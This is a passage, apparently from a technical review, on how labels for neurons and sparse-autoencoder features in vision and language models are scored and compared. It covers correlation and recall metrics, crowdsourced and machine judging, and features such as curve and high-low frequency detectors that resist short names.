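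Adding random images to those with the highest activations does not always make a score reliable. OpenAI researchers used a similar mix of text passages in 2023 to score labels for neurons in a language model. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random inputs. Correlation passes both sanity tests on an ordinary sample, but it failed on this one because its score fell only 60 percent of the time when they added extra labels.

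In the rare-feature example, only 1 percent of the images fit the broad label without activating the unit. The chance that 25 random images include none of these is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 percent, and then the broad label gets a perfect correlation. A label that is too narrow does much worse, because it misses about half of the 25 top images. Tests with equal numbers of activating and other images, such as the detection test of Meissen and colleagues, have the same problem. With 100 of each, the sample would contain only about one image that the broad label wrongly fits, so even F1 would be close to 1.

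*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) retested 300 of OpenAI's labels for language-model neurons, all of which had originally scored at least 0.8. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, many had relatively low F1 scores.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found another weakness of samples that mix top and random inputs. OpenAI's published data files list each neuron's top passages first. A rule that ignored the label and predicted activity for every word in the first five passages had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4's predictions, which did use the label, had a correlation of 0.160. A correlation of 0.160 on these samples is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, although this doesn't show that GPT-4 was following the order of the passages. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get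 without the label, and checking that the score falls sharply when each unit gets another unit's label. Both checks would work for images too, since a judge that receives heatmaps might pick out the activating images from the shape of the highlighted region rather than from the label.

### Units of known function

The sanity tests show whether a score falls when a label gets worse, but not whether the metric can find the right label among many others. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on units whose function is known, such as a classifier's outputs. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, they scored every output with every class name. That makes a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct, and a perfect metric would give all the correct pairs higher scores than any of the others. The researchers summarized how close each metric came with a number between 0 and 1, averaged over ten sets of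 image and language units:

| Metric | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Precision | 0.804 |
| AUC | 0.765 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.757 |
| Recall | 0.672 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 0.661 |

Recall's average covers very different results. It scored 0.999 on the 1,000 ImageNet classes with human labels, where no class is much broader than another, so no vague label could win. When the team added 400 broader categories, each with its own unit, recall dropped to 0.083, while correlation still scored 0.940. Recall can therefore look reliable in an evaluation where none of the candidate labels are too broad.

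Cosine similarity came second, but it depends on the unit's average activation, so a unit with a high average matches labels that fit almost everything. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of some units in a bird classifier, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The next layer of a network can cancel out such a constant, so it isn't evidence of what a unit detects. The result for correlation didn't change because correlation subtracts the average first, which makes it the safest single choice.

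Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on this ranking, since class outputs may differ from units in the middle of a network. They also describe the sanity tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a metric that fails should not be used alone, and one that passes may still have other faults. No metric can distinguish two labels with the same cₜ, such as "dog" and "grass" when the two always appear together.

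The framework also covers only what activates a unit, not what the unit does to the output. Oikarinen and Weng tested this effect by replacing a unit's real activations with those predicted from its label. They compared the resulting change in the classifier's error with the change from replacing every activation with the unit's average. A score of 1 means the predictions work as well as the real activations, and 0 means they work no better than the average. Their own labels, which are weighted sums of concepts, had by far the best correlation but scored only 0.073 on a ResNet-50. Labels from the earlier methods they tested scored at most 0.022.

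### How many images a score needs

A sound metric can still give a misleading number if too few images fit the label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a score on a sample can stray from its true value. For inverse AUC, the error stays below

√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of images and ρ is the share that fit the label. Each ImageNet class appears in 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so ρ is 0.001. With δ at 0.05, the limit is 0.19, which is large for a score on which guessing gives 0.5. If a program picks the best of 1,000 labels, the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once, and the limit rises to 0.33. Typical errors are smaller than these limits.

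In simulations with a concept this rare, inverse AUC and precision needed many more images than IoU or recall for a reliable estimate. (The paper swaps the usual meanings of "precision" and "recall".) Accuracy needed the fewest, even though it fails both sanity tests.

Yan and colleagues measure how much a label depends on the choice of probing images. They resample the probing dataset 100 times, name the unit each time and report the set of labels that accounts for at least 95 of the runs. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more consistent labels than CLIP-Dissect, possibly because it uses the location of the activation.

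Scores for language-model features can be even less stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) redrew the examples used for scoring and checked whether the same features still ranked highest. For the score based on predicted activations, the rankings were less consistent than chance. Detection scores were the most stable overall, but changing the explainer changed which features scored as most interpretable, even though the average scores were similar. The average over many units may therefore be usable even when the scores of individual units are not.

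### Who decides where the label fits

All these calculations assume that cₜ is right. Human raters make mistakes, and for rare concepts even a moderate error rate can badly distort a score. In their study of crowdsourced evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers were wrong about 13 percent of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose 100 images out of 10,000 show lizards. At that error rate, one rater would mark 87 of them as lizards, along with 1,287 images that have no lizard. A unit that detected lizards perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.21 with that rater's answers.

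The remedy is to use Bayes' rule to turn the ratings into a probability that an image shows the concept. If that probability starts at 1 percent, one "yes" raises it to 6 percent, two raise it to 31 percent, and three raise it to 75 percent. It is better still to take the starting probability for each image from SigLIP's estimate, though the result is then no longer a purely human judgment. Combined with the choice of informative images described earlier, this cut the cost of testing a label to 72 cents, with an expected error in the correlation of 12 to 16 percent.

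Machine judges are cheaper than human ones but can share the explainer's mistakes. Suppose an explainer confuses two breeds of dog and labels a unit with the wrong one. A judge with the same confusion will mark the wrong images as fitting the label. Those images are the ones that activate the unit, so the label gets a high score by any metric, including correlation. Oikarinen and Weng use separate models for explaining and judging for this reason. They point out that an explainer could use a word in a sense no person would understand and still score well if the judge uses it the same way.

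Some recent work still uses one model both to write labels and to score them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), MedGemma 27B describes what a feature's images have in common. A separate run of MedGemma then gets the same images and has to pick out that description from a list of five, where the other four describe randomly chosen features. The paper argues that separate runs with different prompts keep the model from recognizing its own work. But if MedGemma misreads a structure in a scan, it will probably misread it both times. The test is also close to recall, because a description that is too broad can still be picked if the other four fit worse.

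*DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failures in automated labeling, uses Llama both to explain language-model features and to score the explanations. It acknowledges that a model may prefer its own output, and argues that this matters less when the judge classifies examples instead of rating quality. That is plausible if the model prefers its own style, but classification doesn't correct a misunderstanding that the explainer and judge share.

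Using a different model as the judge, or several, helps only to a limited extent because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. This inflates the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent.

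Neither study tested labels for image units, but there is some reassuring evidence for these. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared SigLIP's scores with those from human raters, methods that did well on one generally did well on the other. This supports using SigLIP to compare methods on ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that SigLIP is right about any particular label, or about medical scans. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted examples to estimate how often they are wrong and which mistakes they share. For image units, people, or specialists for scans, would decide whether a label fits each image in a sample. The sample would need to include images that fit the label but don't activate the unit, since those show when a label is too broad.

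## Which methods give the best labels in direct comparison?

Nearly every naming method outperformed the methods it was compared with in the paper that introduced it. Describe-and-Dissect beat CLIP-Dissect, INVERT beat Network Dissection, and MAIA beat MILAN, but each team picked its own units, images and score. Two other studies each tested several methods the same way, one using generated images and the other using paid human raters, and they ranked the methods differently.

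### Turning each label into pictures

Kopf and colleagues designed CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, to score any label, including free-form phrases that no dataset has annotations for. It takes three steps:

1. Have an image generator make 50 pictures of what the label describes, with a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each picture and on each photograph in a control set, usually validation images from the network's own dataset.
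3. Compare the two lists of activations.

The comparison gives two scores. AUC is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. The mean activation difference is

(average on generated pictures − average on control photographs) / standard deviation on control photographs

If the control photographs average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the generated pictures average 1.6, the mean difference is 4 standard deviations. AUC reaches its maximum once every generated picture activates the feature more than every control photograph does, but the mean difference keeps growing as the generated pictures' activations increase. Both scores can be high for a label that is too narrow.

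To check CoSy's scores, Kopf and colleagues used 50 class outputs from each of four ImageNet classifiers. The true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names scored between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The mean differences were 6.5 to 13.1 for true names and about zero for random ones. Generated pictures activated the outputs slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. This is a fairly easy test, since image generators draw ImageNet classes well and a random name is usually very wrong, so it doesn't show that CoSy can distinguish between closely related labels such as "poodle" and "dog".

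The researchers then compared three methods on 50 randomly chosen units near the end of each of six networks. These are the average AUCs:

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
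| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT came first or tied for first by AUC on five of the six, but it also chooses its labels by AUC, which Kopf and colleagues acknowledge may favor it. Several of the gaps in AUC are too small to mean much with only 50 units. By mean difference, CLIP-Dissect was ahead on every network except ViT-B/16. When Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the test on 100 units per network, CLIP-Dissect beat INVERT by 0.05 on both the ImageNet ResNet-18 and the Places365 ResNet-50.

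MILAN did little better than guessing. It often wrote labels such as "white areas", "nothing" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't draw reliably. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good label should be easy for people to understand. "Similar patterns" fails that test, but "white areas" is easy to understand and may be correct for some units.

The researchers tested 50 units in each of several layers of a ResNet-18, and labels generally scored worse in lower layers, most clearly on the mean difference. Synthesized images for some units in the second layer showed simple patterns, but the labels named more complex things. The image generator may also explain part of the lower scores, since textures and other abstract concepts are harder to draw than animals.

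FALCON also scored near chance, but Kopf and colleagues had turned off the cutoffs that normally limit it to a minority of units, so that it would label a random sample. In a separate comparison on the 27 units that passed the original cutoffs, FALCON still had lower mean differences than INVERT and CLIP-Dissect.

### Paying people to check the whole range

Oikarinen and colleagues ran a crowdsourced study comparing five labeling methods. They picked 100 random units from the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. Each method labeled every unit with a single concept, which made 1,000 pairs of units and labels. Raters saw 15 real photographs at a time and selected those that contained a given concept, such as a ground beetle.

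The score was the correlation between these judgments and the unit's activations over the whole probing dataset. Estimating it for a rare concept takes many judgments. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 photographs, a random sample of 90 has a 91 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case the correlation can't be calculated.

Importance sampling, the favoring of informative images described earlier, gets around this. The correlation is an average to which each image contributes one term:

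hᵢ = (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

where aᵢ is the activation on image i and cᵢ is the presence of the concept. The best plan is to draw each image with a probability proportional to the size of hᵢ, ignoring its sign. Nobody knows cᵢ before asking the raters, so Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP's estimate of it and added a small constant to give every image some chance. To correct for the uneven choice, they then multiplied each result by

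(1/N) / qᵢ

where N is the number of images and qᵢ is the probability of drawing image i. An image that is 100 times as likely to appear as in a random sample therefore counts for a hundredth as much. If SigLIP guesses badly, the estimate becomes noisier, but it should still be about right on average. Sampling by activation alone, without SigLIP, also worked much better than random sampling.

Importance sampling gave a 30-fold saving, and pooling the ratings with Bayes' rule cut the number needed by a further factor of about five. Two people rated each of 90 images per label, and the study cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without these techniques.

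The table gives the average correlations. In the columns marked "ratings", every image started with the same 1 percent probability of showing the concept. In those marked "plus SigLIP", the starting probability came from SigLIP.

| Method | ResNet-50, ratings | Transformer, ratings | ResNet-50, plus SigLIP | Transformer, plus SigLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.211 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
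| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, even though it could use only one concept per unit. But this version also gets its labels from SigLIP, so the "ratings" columns are the fairer test. In those columns, it led the next method by 0.02 on the ResNet and 0.03 on the transformer, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02 for each average. It is probably the best of the five by this measure, though not by a wide margin.

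Labeling all 2,048 units in the ResNet layer on one graphics card took about five minutes with CLIP-Dissect, an hour with Linear Explanations, 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect and 255 hours with MAIA.

Both studies come from people with a stake in the result. Some CoSy researchers had developed INVERT, and some researchers on the crowdsourced study had developed Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect. But the latter group had also helped develop Describe-and-Dissect, which had the lowest average.

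### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for 4 percent of the variation in the unit's activation. To see what this means in practice, suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 images, always at the same strength. Three very different labels would each have a correlation of about 0.2:

| Images the label fits | How many of these activate the unit | Activating images the label misses |
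|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 79 |
| About 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 96 |

The first label is far better than chance, since only one in 100 random images activates the unit. But anyone using it to predict the unit's response would be wrong about four out of five images that fit the label, and would miss most of the images that activate the unit. You can't tell from the score alone which of the three situations applies. Such a label is good enough for shortlisting units to examine, but not for concluding that a unit detects only lizards.

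The real labels may be somewhat better than this suggests. Raters' mistakes and differences in strength among the activating images both lower the correlation, and a one-concept label can't predict those differences. Individual labels also vary widely around the average. In their published examples, Oikarinen and colleagues color a label green if its correlation is at least 0.25 and red if it is below 0.15. By that standard, the average label from MAIA, INVERT or Describe-and-Dissect would be red.

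### Why the language-model methods didn't win

Oikarinen and colleagues were somewhat surprised that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did no better than simpler methods, since both can produce very accurate descriptions. They suggest two reasons. First, both methods focus on the images that activate a unit most strongly, so their labels are often too specific to cover weaker activations. Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations fits its labels to the whole range of activations. Second, the quality of the language-model labels varied more from unit to unit, and a few very poor labels can lower the average.

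Describe-and-Dissect was second on the ResNet in the "ratings" column but last on the transformer. Zaigrajew and colleagues report a bug in its original code that affects vision transformers. If the crowdsourced study used that code, the bug could explain part of the poor result.

The researchers also warn against applying their ranking to other kinds of unit. SAE directions tend to have a single meaning, so the images that activate them most strongly may be enough to name them, which would favor language-model methods. Network Dissection did badly in the automated screening that selected the five methods, but it might do better on lower layers or on networks trained on places, which suit its vocabulary. Crowdworkers may also favor simple labels over ones that require expert knowledge.

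### Why the order changes

The ranking of methods depends mostly on the metric. On the six networks that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, Describe-and-Dissect had an average AUC of 0.76, below CLIP-Dissect (0.84) and INVERT (0.82). But when they correlated real activations with SigLIP's similarities, Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.041 and the other two scored 0.024 each. They attribute its low AUC to cropping, which can produce fragments that the captioner describes too broadly, for example as "various perched creatures". Such a broad label is a poor prompt for exciting a unit, but it may cover more of the unit's weaker activations.

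Scores with the same name may not be comparable either. For CLIP-Dissect on the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, the correlation based on SigLIP was 0.033 in this study and 0.190 in the screening by Oikarinen and colleagues. The two teams convert SigLIP's output differently, which may explain much of the gap.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, found another reversal, this time with SAE directions among the units. Their method, CSP, looks for a contrasting image for each exemplar: the most similar image, according to CLIP, that activates the unit less than average. It then removes what the two have in common:

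v = e⁺ − γ(e⁺ · e⁻)e⁻

Here e⁺ and e⁻ are CLIP's lists of numbers for the exemplar and the contrasting image, and γ sets how much to remove. CSP combines the results for 30 exemplars and picks the closest label. SemanticLens, the method it builds on, skips the subtraction. The last two columns of this table are averages over two ResNets and two SAEs, with 200 units from each:

| Method | Activation on generated pictures, ResNet-50 | Activation on generated pictures, one SAE | AUC | Correlation |
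|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28% | 50% | 0.81 | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31% | 53% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| CSP | 34% | 57% | 0.87 | 0.242 |
| Linear Explanations | 31% | 54% | 0.87 | 0.276 |

The activations are percentages of the unit's maximum on real images. CSP and Linear Explanations each did best on the measure closest to what they are designed to do. CSP found the labels whose pictures most activated the unit, and Linear Explanations best predicted activations on real photographs.

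The contrasting images corrected one SAE label from "spider" to "spider web", because they contained insects and spiders but no webs. For a feature that other methods had labeled "elephant", they led to the worse label "elephant tree", because they showed other animals and the subtraction removed too much of what elephants share with them. Reducing γ to 0.5 fixed this. Meissen and colleagues had found that close real images made poor negatives, but their search, unlike this one, could return images that activate the feature.

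The choice of vocabulary can matter as much as the choice of method. Bouanani and colleagues started with the class names from a larger version of ImageNet, then added labels that a multimodal language model, InternVL3, had written for the units. With the longer list, CLIP-Dissect's activation on generated pictures for the ResNet-50 rose from 31 to 39 percent, higher than CSP had reached with the original list. For this SAE, the methods chose one of the added labels for 28 to 37 percent of the features. This suggests using a language model to write candidate labels and another method to choose among them based on the full range of activations.

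How the methods rank can also depend on the subject of the images. Bouanani and colleagues repeated the test on 64 SAE features from a model for detecting skin cancer. Linear Explanations, which had the highest correlation on ordinary images, had one of the lowest here, at 0.14. CLIP-Dissect had the highest, at 0.21. After GPT-5.2 supplied medical labels, CSP with γ at 0.5 had the highest correlation, at 0.25, and Linear Explanations had the lowest, at 0.18. The sample is small, and the researchers suspect that they hadn't tuned Linear Explanations well for these features.

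### Do stronger explainers and SAE features change the result?

None of this settles whether language-model methods are better for SAE features. Bouanani and colleagues compared only methods that choose from a list. In the tests by Ferrando and colleagues, combining top images with steering did best overall, but no single method was best for every feature. For each feature, they ranked the labels from top images, steering and the combination on several metrics and kept the best one. Labels from steering alone and top images alone were kept about equally often. Even then, only about 5,000 of the 7,690 active features had a label that passed their quality cutoffs.

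A stronger explainer writes better labels, up to a point. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) divided each image into 16 squares, captioned every square, and had a language model write a label from the captions and activations. The same model then used the label to predict activations on other images. For one SAE, the correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.20 with the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, 0.33 with 4 billion, 0.35 with 12 billion and 0.33 with 26 billion. Shuffling the captions reduced the correlation to about zero, so the model was using them.

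The SAE made a bigger difference. Across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset, the average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The lowest scores came from SAEs in which about 20 percent of the directions were active at once, and the highest from a type in which fewer than 1 percent were. These scores come from equal numbers of top and random images, which can hide overly broad labels, so they aren't comparable with the 0.195 from the crowdsourced study. In a small survey on two features, Gemma's labels and predictions scored higher than those from 16 people, at 0.66 and 0.88 compared with 0.51 and 0.63.

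*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger explainer, GPT-5.6-Terra, which OpenAI released in July 2026. The model labeled each of 1,000 SAE features from the images that activated the feature most, then used the label to predict which of two new images would activate the feature more. The researchers made the task hard by pairing images that looked similar overall but activated the feature very differently. The model chose correctly 71 to 74 percent of the time on ImageNet, where guessing would give 50 percent. It managed only 59 to 63 percent on collections of bird and car images, where a feature may depend on the density of a pattern or the shade of a tail feather.

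## What happens when no word fits the feature?

GPT-5.6-Terra may have struggled with birds and cars because no short phrase captures the shade of a tail feather. An explainer that can't find the right words usually writes a phrase that fits the exemplars anyway, and a reader can't tell this phrase from a correct one. This silent failure can happen with very different kinds of unit, including some whose features do have a name that the method failed to find.

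### Words that are right but too coarse

Neuron 3b:379 in InceptionV1 is one of a family of curve detectors, but *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) shows that the word "curve" leaves out details of what it responds to. The neuron is very sensitive to orientation, and the images that inhibit it most contain curves turned more than 45 degrees away from its preferred angle. It is much less sensitive to radius, and even a straight edge at the right angle excites it a little. A longer phrase could add the angle and the tolerance for different radii.

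Ordinary words can't capture some other details. The researchers drew artificial curves and varied their angle and curvature in small steps. The best drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, but barely visible changes moved it by several standard deviations. The researchers regard these jumps as a weakness of the network. No everyday description predicts them, so even a very good label would not score perfectly.

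Many of the photographs that most strongly activate the curve neuron show clocks, so an explainer working from example images could easily label it "clock". People can also miss the feature. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and found no curve in many of the images that activated the neuron. When the team visualized what had activated it, faint curves appeared in many of those images. Images hand-labeled as having clear or imperfect curves accounted for only 55 percent of the neuron's total activation, so a test based on those labels would have scored the correct word, "curve", too low.

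### Positions and relations

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions. They used an SAE to split its activations into 32,000 directions, about eight of which are active at any one position. Three unusual directions are active throughout the dataset and show only whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture.

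A feature that represents the bottom of the picture is easy to describe, but example images are unlikely to suggest that description. The feature is active in every photograph, so no particular photographs stand out. Crops of its most active patches would probably show grass, floors and pavement, which would make "ground" seem a good label. Pasting a patch of sky at the bottom of a picture would reveal the mistake, because the feature would still be active there.

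Fel and colleagues ranked directions by their importance to a classifier built on DINOv2, multiplying each direction's average activation by the weight the classifier gives it. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three directions was active across the background and inactive on the animal.

To find out what caused this activation, they hid random parts of the picture, using 8,000 runs of the model for each explanation. They then calculated, for each spot i,

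Γᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1]

where x is the picture, m is a random mask, f is the activation of the masked picture, and mᵢ = 1 means that spot i stayed visible. A high Γᵢ means that the activation tends to be high when that spot is visible. The highest values lay on the animal, although the direction was active everywhere else. With the animal hidden, the activation in the background vanished. Fel and colleagues call these directions "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a kind of negation: the object is in the picture, but not here.

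A direction can activate on the background around an animal but not on the animal itself. If the animal is a rabbit in a meadow, the heatmap highlights the meadow, so an explainer would write "grass". But an empty meadow would not activate the direction, and a rabbit on a carpet presumably would. Han and colleagues found similar mismatches in CLIP between where activation peaks and what causes it, but here the animal causes the activation and is the only part of the image where the direction is inactive.

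The masking is good evidence that the animal causes the activation, but weaker evidence for negation. Only about eight directions can be active at one position, so this one may be inactive on the rabbit simply because eight others fit better there. In that case, "background of a picture with a rabbit" would describe the direction just as well.

Relations between objects are not always hard to name. Naghashyar and colleagues obtained the label "facing direction relations" for one feature, with an F1 of 0.8. When they removed a feature for "above" from the model, its accuracy fell by 15.5 points on questions about that relation and by 0.1 points on general questions. The feature's role was therefore close to the word's meaning. But the explainer had help from the questions that came with the pictures, and no comparable text is available for a direction in DINOv2.

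### Combinations, technical terms and patterns nobody expected

Sometimes every part of a feature has a name but the whole does not. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex that responds most strongly to a round, glossy shape with a bright highlight, set in skin or another organic texture. "Eye" is the obvious word, but a wet black pebble on moss might also fit, so the team instructed its language model to describe shapes and surfaces instead of naming objects. The resulting description was usable but incomplete, since pictures generated from it did not fully reflect the neuron's insensitivity to background color.

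In other cases a word exists, but mainly specialists use it. Hundreds of the DINOv2 directions are active only on registers, which are extra slots where the model can store information about the whole picture. Fel and colleagues inspected the images and concluded that some of these directions respond to motion blur, wide-angle distortion or caustics, the bright patterns that light makes after passing through water or curved glass. An explainer that lacks the term "caustics" would probably label that direction "water" or "swimming pool". It would also have no active region to use as evidence, because a register doesn't correspond to any part of the picture.

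A missing technical term is the easiest of these problems to fix, because someone can supply it. Naming the tissue feature for hypochromasia requires both the term and better example images, because the images that activate it most strongly may be empty slides.

The feature may also be something people had never thought to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes an unexpected family of fifteen neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. For the neuron mixed3a:136, the strongest images include the feathers on a hummingbird's head against a blurred background, the lattice of a microphone, brushed metal beside a shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. These images have no object in common, and some don't contain the edge of an object, so "boundary" is also the wrong name.

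The researchers confirmed their interpretation by drawing patterns with more detail on one side than the other and rotating them. Each neuron preferred a narrow range of angles. They then traced the connections from the previous layer and found that detectors of fine texture excite the neuron on one side and inhibit it on the other, while detectors of smooth texture do the reverse. They also found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, about 30 percent of the way through each network.

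Photographers have a related term, "bokeh", for the look of the out-of-focus parts of a picture, but it covers only the blurred side and doesn't indicate direction. Once people had noticed the pattern, however, about ten words were enough to describe it. Nobody can give examples of features that haven't been noticed yet, so there is no good estimate of how many there are.

### How a method arrives at the wrong label

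Suppose someone had run the usual methods on mixed3a:136 before anyone understood it. We can only predict the results, but each prediction follows from how the method works.

If a fixed concept vocabulary contains "mesh" and "feather" but no term for changes in detail, a unit that detects such changes will get whichever word matches it best, just as "crosswalk" was used for horizontal lines. Network Dissection might leave the unit unnamed, which would at least make the failure visible, but CLIP-Dissect would still assign it a word.

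A captioner isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, but it learned from descriptions that mostly mention objects, so it would tend to write about birds and electronic devices. Highlighting the active region helps only if a familiar word describes what is inside it, and here the region contains half of one thing and half of another.

A language model can compare all the exemplars, notice that they share no object, and look for a more general description, such as "close-up of a textured object against a soft background", which would fit most of them. Zhang and colleagues allowed their explainer to reply that it could find no pattern, but that option rarely helps, because a model can usually find some general description.

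A score based on the images that most strongly activate the unit would be high for the close-up label because, as Oikarinen and colleagues showed, such a score measures only recall. If the unit is active on 100 of 10,000 images, for example, the label might fit 90 of those 100 but also 1,500 images that don't activate the unit.

| Metric | Score of the close-up label |
|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 |
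| Precision | 0.06 |
| IoU | 0.06 |
| Correlation | 0.20 |

Recall is excellent even though the unit stays inactive on 94 percent of the images that fit the label. Precision and IoU show the problem. The correlation of 0.20 is a less clear sign, because it is about the average for the best method in the crowdsourced comparison. A researcher who got that score would have no particular reason to suspect this label more than the others.

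Comparing the label with descriptions written by people is no more reliable. Kopf and colleagues object that this tests agreement about the most activating images, not whether the words describe what the neuron does. If a person and a program both write "clock" for a curve detector, they agree perfectly even though the label is wrong.

### How much can a description carry?

Lad and colleagues tested whether a short text description of a neuron preserves enough information to produce new images that activate it. They used recordings from two areas of the macaque brain, V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, and V4, a middle stage. For each area, a network learned to predict how every neuron responds to an image. The team kept only the neurons whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with the recorded averages, which were 438 neurons in V1 (84 percent of those recorded) and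 205 in V4 (52 percent).

The procedure has six steps:

1. Predict each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and take the 15 strongest and 15 weakest.
2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro write a paragraph about each photograph, detailed enough for someone to redraw it.
3. Give the language model only these paragraphs, and have it describe what excites the neuron and what suppresses it.
4. Turn each description into 15 varied prompts and generate pictures with Imagen 4.0.
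5. Try every rotation of each picture, along with small shifts and changes of size, and keep the version with the most extreme predicted response.
6. Find where the best picture ranks among the responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

The language model made only one attempt per neuron. As a control, the researchers ran random photographs through the same search for the best rotation, position and size. They tested suppression only on neurons with enough ordinary activity to suppress, 343 in V1 and 166 in V4.

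The table gives the percentage of neurons whose best picture reached the top 5 or 1 percent of responses (for exciting descriptions) or the bottom 5 or 1 percent (for suppressing ones).

| Description | Extreme 5%, described | Extreme 5%, random | Extreme 1%, described | Extreme 1%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 96.1 | 8.8 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6 | 13.3 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
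| V1, exciting | 96.1 | 8.1 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6 | 23.5 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

Language descriptions worked well in three of the four rows. Most V4 neurons respond to combinations of form, color and texture that have no name of their own, but a short description was still enough to produce an effective picture. The controls show that the search over rotations could not have produced these results alone.

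The test is lenient in that it counts only the best picture. A description that leads to 15 pictures can pass even if 14 of them don't excite the neuron. A description that is too broad can therefore pass because one picture happens to work, and one that is too narrow isn't penalized for what it omits. The 96 percent figure means that the descriptions contain something that excites the neuron, not that they predict its response to any given image.

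The search also supplies information missing from the description. V1 neurons are sharply tuned to the angle of an edge, but the image generator can't draw an edge at a requested angle, so Lad and colleagues tried all rotations. The description only had to convey an edge or a pattern of stripes, and the program found the angle. Angle is what distinguishes one curve detector in InceptionV1 from another, so the V1 result doesn't show that a description could distinguish them.

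The weak result for suppression in V1 has several possible explanations. An image can fail to match a neuron's preferences in many ways, and a single description may cover only one of them. Language may lack precise enough terms for angles and the spacing of stripes. Or the terms may exist but rarely appear in text, or the models that write captions and draw pictures may handle them badly. Lad and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They also suggest that even a roughly drawn picture should fall within the broad range of images that suppress a neuron. That would make suppression easier to achieve than excitation, but the opposite happened.

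The difference between V1 and V4 isn't purely a matter of language either. The V1 images were grayscale, the V4 images were in color, and the two predictive models used different networks. No monkey saw the new pictures, so all the responses to them were predictions. Gemini, Imagen and the network behind the V4 model also learned from images that overlap heavily with ImageNet, so they may agree with one another more than with a real neuron. But the random photographs also came from ImageNet and did far worse, so this overlap can't explain the whole effect.

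Some of these limits matter less for the study of artificial networks. The V4 model predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of activations in a ResNet-50, so each modeled neuron is a unit of an image network. The finding that a description can lead to an image that drives the modeled neuron holds whether or not that image would also drive the monkey's neuron.

### Would a longer description be enough?

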